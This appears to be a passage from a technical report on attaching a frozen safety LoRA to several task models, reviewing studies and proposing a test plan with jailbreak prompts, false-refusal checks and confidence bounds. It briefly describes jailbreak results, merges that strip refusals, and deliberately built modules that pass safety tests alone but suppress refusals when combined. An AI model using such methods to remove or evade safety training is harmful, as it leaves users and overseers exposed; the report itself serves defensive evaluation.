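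The LoRA made all three models much safer and barely reduced their abilities. The Llama result is the most convincing, because the LoRA came within half a point of full fine-tuning's ASR without the collapse on MMLU. The fully fine-tuned model scored 9 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25, so it had probably stopped giving answers the test accepts on most questions rather than lost knowledge. The researchers noticed that fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests, but their results tables don't include a false refusal rate, so it's unclear how much of this problem the LoRA avoided.

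To explain the difference, they compared the eight input directions that each update responded to most strongly with the original matrix's top eight. The highest similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for the LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRAs trained on finance or code had higher similarities than the safety LoRA and damaged general abilities more. The safety LoRA's updates were larger than full fine-tuning's in most layers, so it didn't preserve abilities just by changing the weights less. It also shifted the model's internal vectors less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts but more on jailbreaks, as a safety module should.

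The original matrix and the module can respond to the same inputs even when the two sets of directions are orthogonal, contrary to the theory behind this comparison. A typical weight matrix responds at least weakly to almost every direction in its input, and the comparison covers only eight out of thousands. The derivation also covers only a single layer. Even if the module and the matrix respond to entirely separate inputs, the module changes the layer's output, and that change passes to every later layer.

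### Whether the two papers study different things

The papers' findings might be compatible, because one paper examines alignment already built into a model and the other examines a module newly added to it. Long training on many goals at once might entangle safety with everything else the model learns, while a small module trained only on refusals might stay separate.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Ponkshe and colleagues also tested new safety training. They fine-tuned pretrained models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, and repeated their weight analyses on a Llama-3.2 1B model that they had trained for safety with DPO. They reached the same conclusions. However, the BeaverTails training didn't make the models very safe. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74. Results from such weak safety training may not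 apply to an effective safety module.

The type of training probably matters more. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout, and their results agree with the other paper, which found much more overlap with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

The two papers also measure different kinds of overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with one another, using the directions each update writes to. The other paper compares an update with the original weights, using the directions the update reads from. An update could read from unusual directions and still write to the same directions as every other update, so both papers could be right about the same module.

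Neither paper measures how far a frozen safety LoRA overlaps with a separately trained task LoRA, which is what the company needs to know. The second paper is good evidence that a safety LoRA can leave a base model's abilities mostly intact. But low similarity to the base weights doesn't make A_S B_T small, so it doesn't protect the safety module from changes that a task module makes in earlier layers.

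### Whether every task needs the same correction

A frozen safety module applies the same weight changes to every task model. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether different task modules need similar changes. The researchers trained pairs of LoRAs in eight subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained one LoRA in each pair only on the subject's data and the other on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first LoRA's update from the second's gives the correction that would have made the first, unsafe LoRA safe.

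On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections for different subjects were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 over 5,488 comparisons. The two modules in a pair were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.207 between their updates. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary module safe.

The conclusion is plausible, since each task module changes the signals in its own way, but the comparison lacks an important control. The 0.207 compares two whole updates from the same subject, not two corrections. Two pairs trained on the same subject with different random seeds might also have produced nearly unrelated corrections, because many different updates can produce the same behaviour. The low similarity would then reflect the randomness of training, not what each subject requires of a correction. A correction that differs from the one training would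 have found can also still work, as SafeGene's frozen modules did to varying degrees on 20 task models.

The models' internal activity was much more consistent. In aligned models, a single direction in the internal vectors largely controls refusal, and Arazzi and colleagues measured how far their repaired modules moved the vectors along it. At the last layer before the output, the modules moved the vectors for harmful prompts by 36.7 and those for harmless questions in each module's own subject by only 6.1. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist, but argue that controlling refusal at one point in a fixed model doesn't mean that safety has a stable place of its own in the weights. Together, these results suggest that task models may need different weight changes to produce a similar shift towards refusal.

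Arazzi and colleagues trained a network, NeWTral, to take an unsafe module's weights and produce a repaired version. It blends the outputs of two translators, one cautious and one aggressive, and a small router sets the proportions for each matrix. Across seven base models, the average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13%, and the repaired modules' answers to harmless questions stayed about 88% similar to the original modules' answers.

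The aggressive translator also shows the risk of applying one correction to everything. Used alone, it made modules from different subjects nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.909, compared with 0.085 for modules trained on real safety data. It lowered the ASR, but accuracy on the modules' own subjects fell by an average of 23 points. With the router, accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

NeWTral worked less well on third-party modules. On 14 LoRAs from Hugging Face, the share of coherent, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two of the modules didn't improve. It also needs a separate translator for each base model, trained on many pairs of safe and unsafe modules, so a company with three task models would probably find it easier to retrain them.

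### Which layers and parts carry safety

If safety depended on only a few layers, the company could attach the module there and have fewer mixed products to worry about. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), by Wang, Ma and colleagues, a different team from SafeGene's, tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The team used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vector into thousands of features, each of which ideally represents one concept. At each chosen layer, they found the features that differed most between safe and unsafe answers and used the corresponding directions as starting values for a LoRA's B matrices. They then trained the LoRA on safety data. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the safety rate is the share that scored 1 or 2.

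| Layers used | Average harmfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.27 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 1.22 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 1.21 | 96.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 1.17 | 96.8% |
| All 26 | 1.38 | 92.4% |

An ordinary LoRA reached 87.6%. The four chosen layers did better than all 26, just as SafeGene did better with 70% of its layers than with all of them. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that layers without safety information add noise. They found the clearest separation between safe and unsafe answers in layers 15 to 23, and almost none in layers 0 to 6. Yet layer 5 alone did nearly as well as layer 20. Evidently, a layer where safe and unsafe answers look alike can be a good place to intervene, perhaps because later layers amplify the change.

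The most useful result for the company may be that one layer came within 0.6 points of the best combination. A safety module in a single layer is much easier to study, because the company only has to check how each task module changes the input to that layer and what later layers do with its output. Placing the module in an earlier layer means that fewer task updates affect its input but more act on its output. The experiment didn't attach the module to any task models, so it doesn't show which position is better for reuse.

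Arazzi and colleagues' pairs suggest that safety training changes much more of a module. For each A or B matrix, they measured the size of the difference between the safe and unsafe versions relative to the size of the unsafe one:

need = ‖W_safe − W_unsafe‖ / ‖W_unsafe‖

The average need for correction was highest, at 0.967, in the matrix that writes a layer's feed-forward output back into the model's internal vector. It was between 0.73 and 0.80 for the other types of matrix, so every type needed more than a small correction. The router estimated this need well from simple statistics of the unsafe weights (a correlation of 0.846), and its settings were almost unrelated to depth (−0.094). The published correlations imply that the need had at most a weak linear trend with depth.

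These figures probably exaggerate how widely safety is spread. Two training runs can produce very different A and B matrices that give nearly the same update. When Arazzi and colleagues compared corrections across subjects, they avoided this problem by multiplying the matrices first, but here they measured the matrices separately.

*Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation* (DAPA, 2024) also suggests that the feed-forward halves are a sensible place to try next. It transfers safety by copying selected weights, mainly feed-forward rather than attention weights, from an aligned model into an unaligned one. SafeGene put its LoRA in two attention matrices per layer and still reduced the ASR, so a safety module can also work outside the feed-forward halves.

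Training a module in chosen layers shows where a new change can produce refusals, while comparing safe and unsafe modules shows where ordinary training put the refusal behavior. Neither method shows which layers will still produce refusals once a task module has changed their inputs.

### Training modules to interfere less

*LoRI* (2025) proposes a training method meant to prevent interference between modules. The method fills each module's A matrices with random numbers and freezes them, then trains only selected entries of the B matrices. The paper reports that this trains up to 95% fewer parameters than LoRA and reduces interference when developers merge modules for different tasks. Its experiments include language understanding, mathematics, code and safety training.

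The method works because random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 16 random directions capture on average about 0.4% (16/4096) of the squared length of any vector. Two modules with separate random A matrices therefore respond to almost entirely different input directions, and their updates to a matrix are nearly orthogonal whatever their B matrices contain.

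However, this separation applies only to two updates to the same matrix. Both modules still respond to the same text, because an input vector normally has some component in each set of directions. Between layers, interference depends on A_S B_T, which isn't controlled by making A_S orthogonal to A_T. A random A_S picks up only about 0.4% of the task module's earlier output, in squared length, but it picks up just as little of the harm signal. The safety module would need a larger B to compensate, and that would also amplify the interference. So *LoRI* is a reasonable way to reduce conflicts within layers, but there is less reason to expect it to remove the mixed products.

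A more direct approach would be to freeze the safety module first, then train each task module to avoid writing in the directions that the safety module reads. In a model with 32 layers and one rank-16 safety update per layer, a task update in the first layer would have to avoid at most 31 × 16 = 496 of 4,096 directions. That restriction seems tolerable, although the number grows if the safety module reads through several matrices in each layer. It would only stop the task module from writing directly to those directions. The base model's layers could still carry the task module's changes into them, so the company would have to test whether this approach helps.

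### Signs of entanglement and how to respond

The mildest sign is a safety module that lowers the ASR on the base model but lowers it less on one of the task models. The company should refit the coefficients first, because this takes little compute and leaves the modules unchanged. If the ASR then falls while false refusals and task performance stay about the same, the task module had probably only weakened the safety signal, as in the scalar example.

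It is more worrying if every setting that lowers the ASR also makes the model refuse ordinary requests. The company can compare how likely the model is to refuse harmful prompts and ordinary contract clauses. If it is nearly always more likely to refuse the harmful prompts, a different coefficient may still separate the two groups. If the refusal probabilities overlap heavily at every strength, refitting the same coefficients is unlikely to help.

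The company can next try a different set of layers. To choose them, it can switch off the safety module in a few layers at a time and measure both rates again. If switching it off in the last eight layers removes most of the false refusals but hardly changes the ASR, the company can leave those layers out and refit the rest. But if most of the safety benefit disappears whichever group it switches off, the module probably depends on many layers acting together, and choosing a different set won't solve the problem.

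If the same safety module causes similar trouble on several task models, the modules themselves are probably the problem. A large A_S B_T for many pairs of layers would support this, especially if it is much larger than for a task model on which the safety module works well. The company could then retrain the modules to stay separate. Moving the safety module to other layers requires retraining only that module, while the direct approach above requires retraining every task module.

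The last option is to train safety and the task together, which makes sense when every improvement in safety makes the model somewhat worse at the task. Across seven pretrained models, the paired modules from Arazzi and colleagues had an average ASR of 69.8% when trained only on subject data and 1.4% when also trained on safety data. Accuracy on the subjects was only 2.8 points lower with the safety data. The pretrained models had no refusal training to lose, so the company might see a smaller improvement on its instruction-tuned model. It would also need both kinds of data for each task model, and would have to repeat the training whenever its safety policy changed.

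## Testing the combined model before it is used

The company may have refitted the coefficients or moved the safety module to other layers, and must now approve or reject the combined model. Its approval should cover only these modules, on this version of the base model, at these coefficients. The company needs to test the combination even if it has already approved each module separately, and to test it again if it changes the coefficients.

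### Why approval belongs to the combination

Early evidence on merging supports only part of this rule. In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. A company could respond by testing each model and leaving out the misaligned one.

Harmless training can have the same effect, though. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added skills to instruction-tuned models and tested them on 400 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test set. They counted an attack as successful only if both judges found the answer harmful. A LoRA trained on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-7B from 20% to 28%, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 400 prompts.

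Their main experiment covered 120 merged models, made from three base models, two skills, four merging methods and five coefficients. One skill was mathematics, and the other came from a model altered to stop refusing requests. Mistral-7B, which already had an ASR of 48%, became less safe with either skill. The mathematics skill lowered the measured ASR of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to as little as 9% and 7% respectively, but Ma and colleagues found that most of this drop came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. As they raised the coefficient to add more of the second skill to Qwen, its ASR rose to as much as 61%. The merging method changed the results by at most 3.5 points.

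These merges added one skill at a time, so a safety test of each module alone could have caught the problem. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) deliberately built modules that each pass safety tests but can suppress refusals when combined. It is unclear how often ordinary modules do this by accident. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging a safety adapter with capability adapters can weaken safety.

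### Which combinations to test

A repository with n modules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 modules form 49,995,000 pairs. Running 300 prompts through each pair would produce about 15 billion answers to judge. If each module's coefficient could take five values, every pair would have 25 versions. The same 10,000 modules also form about 167 billion groups of three.

The company has only four combinations to test, because it wants one safety module on four task models. Testing only what it deploys takes the least work, but every new product then has to wait for its tests, and somebody under a deadline may skip them. The company could instead test the combinations it expects to need, put them on a short approved list, and have its software block any others. This avoids the wait, but some of the testing will be wasted. It probably makes sense to combine the two approaches by enforcing the list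 in software and testing and adding combinations only when a product needs them.

Limiting the coefficients during fitting reduces what can go wrong, but the company should then approve only the single setting it chose. It might keep the safety module's coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2, for example, and it should certainly rule out negative values. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting an alignment update from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned one. But a model that passes at both 0.8 and 1.2 could still fail, or refuse too much, at a value between them. Small changes can matter a lot, as Gudipudi and colleagues found when they raised their safety module's strength.

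The company should retest after any change to the base model, a module, a coefficient or the combination formula, and after compressing the modules. Some changes shouldn't affect the model's behaviour, such as folding the same updates into the weights instead of loading them separately. For these, the company could compare the two versions' word probabilities on a few hundred prompts, and skip the full test if they match apart from rounding error.

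A list of approved coefficients can't cover a system that chooses new ones for every prompt. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 modules for each input and weights them by relevance. A pool of 100 modules contains about 5 × 10²⁰ different groups of 20. The paper argues that destructive interference is not a dominant effect, because only about 16% of the selected pairs had updates with negative cosine similarity and benchmark performance was stable. Neither result shows whether the combined model still refuses harmful requests. Approving such a system is much harder than approving fixed coefficients. The company would have to approve the whole pool together with the selection procedure, then test many rewordings of each harmful request, since each may lead to a different combination of modules.

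### A test plan

The company should test task accuracy first, because a model that has lost its abilities can look safe. Ma and colleagues warn that a badly damaged merge may refuse everything, so they report capability next to every safety score. The averaged model that Choudhary and colleagues tested still refused most jailbreak prompts but rated few medical prompts correctly. The company should compare the combined model with the task model without the safety module on the same contracts, and have someone read the summaries. If the combined model's summaries are clearly worse, the company can stop without running the other tests.

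The next test measures the ASR with at least two judges, because Wang and colleagues' two judges disagreed widely about the same models. The company also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and measured each judge's agreement with their labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.78 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.42. Requiring both judges to agree scored 0.66, so adding the weaker judge gave worse verdicts than using the better one alone.

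Requiring both judges to agree that an answer is harmful is also a poor rule for approving a product, because it overlooks any harmful answer that either judge misses. The company should instead have people read every answer that either judge flags, and it should publish each judge's rate separately. The judges need to read the whole answer, since a model can open with a refusal and then comply.

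If outsiders can use the product, the harmful prompts should include known jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues found that a model's results on plain prompts poorly predict its results on jailbreaks. Mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B looked about equally safe on plain prompts, but publicly known jailbreaks succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests for the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% for the Llama merges. A merge of Gemma-2-9B had an ASR of 2% on plain prompts and 60% with jailbreaks. Gemma's ASR with jailbreaks was already 64% before merging, so the merge hadn't caused the weakness. The company should therefore also run the jailbreaks on its base model, or it may blame a module for a weakness the base model already had.

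The next test is for false refusals. XSTest is a reasonable start, but the company also needs a few hundred ordinary requests of the kind its customers send, including some on subjects close to the safety module's training. *AlignMerge* (2025) mentions a safety-trained model that gave blanket refusals to discuss protests or security training. For the contract model, suitable prompts might include harmless clauses about weapons insurance, death benefits or penalties. Even a false refusal rate of 1% can be a nuisance, since it means 100 refusals a day if customers submit 10,000 clauses.

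The fourth step is to test the model with harmful prompts from the new domain, which public test sets rarely cover. For example, someone might ask the contract model to summarise a lease so that the tenant doesn't notice an illegal fee. The test should present this request in the product's usual format, perhaps as an instruction after 20 pages of contract. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples used to fit their coefficients may not cover attacks that look very different from those examples, so good results on general prompts may not carry over.

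If the product holds conversations or uses tools, the company needs to test those too. A whole conversation counts as one test, however many messages it contains. The model should have access to a copy of the real database filled with invented records, and the judge should inspect every query the model issues. The company can skip this step if the model only returns a single summary.

Each task model has to pass separately. *Predicting Mergeability* recommends reporting the worst result as well as the average, which is good advice here. On Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues' safety module lowered the ASR by an average of 10.38 points. The reduction was 14.25 points for the film-review model but only 5.05 for the model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A company that published only the average would overstate the benefit to the second model.

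### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the company runs 300 independent harmful prompts and finds no harmful answers. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 prompts is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-prompt test without a failure. If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts.

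| Independent prompts | Harmful answers | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The upper bound assumes that the prompts are independent. If the company writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 prompts but may have little more information than 30 would give. With 30 prompts and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. The prompts should also be a random sample of the test set. In an earlier analysis, Ma and colleagues took the first prompts in the list, which inflated the measured difference between plain prompts and attacks to about 25 points. They later corrected this with a random sample.

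The bound also assumes that the judges catch every failure. If they miss half of the harmful answers, the upper bound after 300 prompts with no detected failures is about 2%. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it gives no assurance against someone who keeps rewording a request until it works.

Many models would not get near zero failures. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers about one harmful prompt in six with no module added. For a model like this, the company will mostly want to know whether the safety module helped, and 300 prompts may be too few to tell. A fall in the ASR from 20% to 15% is only 1.6 standard errors if the two models answer separate sets of 300 prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise.

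### Keeping test prompts out of the fitting

The company needs to test the combined model on different prompts from the ones it used to fit the coefficients. Fitting selects the coefficients that do best on the fitting prompts, and some settings do well on those by luck. Suppose the company tries 20 settings, each with a true ASR of 1%. Each has a 4.9% chance of producing no failures on 300 prompts. If their failures were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one setting produced none. The real figure is lower because the settings share the same prompts, but a selected setting with no failures on them would still be much weaker evidence than one with no failures on new prompts. The 1% bound holds only for a setting the company chose before it saw the test results.

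Aharon and colleagues note that many published studies choose settings and report final scores on the same data. They avoided this by splitting their mathematics problems into three sets: 50 for early probes, 200 for choosing coefficients and 1,319 for the final test. Only the final test showed that the best setting from their search did worse than halving every module. Wang and colleagues also kept the safety examples they used for building and fitting separate from their safety tests.

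The company should divide the prompts by underlying request, so that it doesn't fit on one wording of a request and test on another. If it refits the coefficients because of failures on the test set, that set has become part of the fitting, and the company needs a fresh sample of prompts to approve the new version. It can still use the old prompts to check that known failures have gone.

### What the release record should contain

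The record should allow another engineer to rebuild the combined model exactly and see why the company approved it. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging adapters can make it harder to trace behaviour to the original data or provider, and calls for proper management of sources. Once the company has folded its modules into one file of weights, it may have no other way of knowing what went into them. For each release, the record should hold:

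- the exact version of the base model
- a hash of every module file and of the finished model (a hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which in practice changes if anything in the file changes), along with where each module came from
- every coefficient, and each module's own scaling factor
- the combination formula, any compression, and the version of the software that carried it out
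- the results with each module removed, at the same coefficients and on the same prompts
- the results for the whole model on every test, with the number of prompts, the judges and the generation settings
- the name of the person who approved it, and the limits they applied.

The first item needs the full version number. Two of the four modules that Aharon and colleagues considered for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 were made for v0.1 or v0.2. Both had updates of a normal size, so only the version check exposed them. The results with modules removed show which behaviours depend on which module, so the company can start investigating a complaint straight away.

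### Accepting the reuse, refitting or training a new module

The company should set its limits before it runs the final test. For the contract model, it might require an ASR no higher than the base model's, a false refusal rate below 1% and a loss of at most one point in accuracy. These limits are a matter of judgement and depend on how much damage a harmful answer or a needless refusal would do. A database model with access to customer records should have stricter limits than a model that only summarises leases.

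| Result | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every test is within the limits, and removing the safety module makes the ASR worse | Accept this combination | Evidence that reuse can work; judgement on the limits |
| The ASR is too high, but false refusals and accuracy leave room for a stronger module | Refit the coefficients, then test on new prompts | Limited evidence |
| No coefficients lower the ASR enough without too many refusals or too much loss of accuracy | Try other layers once, then train a new safety module | Mostly judgement |
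| A new safety LoRA, trained on the same examples, does clearly better | Use the new LoRA | Judgement, supported by evidence from other tasks |
| The base model fails in the same way without any modules | Change the base model or add safeguards outside it | Evidence on where the fault lies; judgement on the remedy |

The first rule has the best support, because Wang and colleagues' frozen modules lowered the average ASR in all 20 of their task models. The removal test matters because a combined model could pass because of its base model alone, even if the safety module contributes nothing.

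Refitting seems less likely to help much. Wang and colleagues measured the contribution of coefficient fitting on only one base model, where it accounted for about a tenth of the total reduction in ASR. One or two rounds of refitting therefore seem enough before the company tries something else, although no experiment has established when to stop.

The third rule follows from how updates mix across layers, which can make harmful and harmless prompts impossible to separate at any coefficient. The algebra shows that this can happen, but nobody seems to have tested whether overlapping refusal probabilities reliably predict that a module can't be repaired. On the fourth rule, Liu and colleagues found that new LoRAs usually matched or beat combinations of public modules on ordinary tasks. There is no equivalent comparison for safety modules, so the company would have to train a new safety LoRA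 to find out whether the same is true of them. It's worth doing this at least once, for the task model on which the frozen module works worst.

*Predicting Mergeability* advises against silently dropping safety adapters that seem likely to merge badly, and recommends keeping a person involved in deployment decisions. If the company releases the contract model without its safety module because the module hurts the summaries, that is a new combination and has to pass the same tests.
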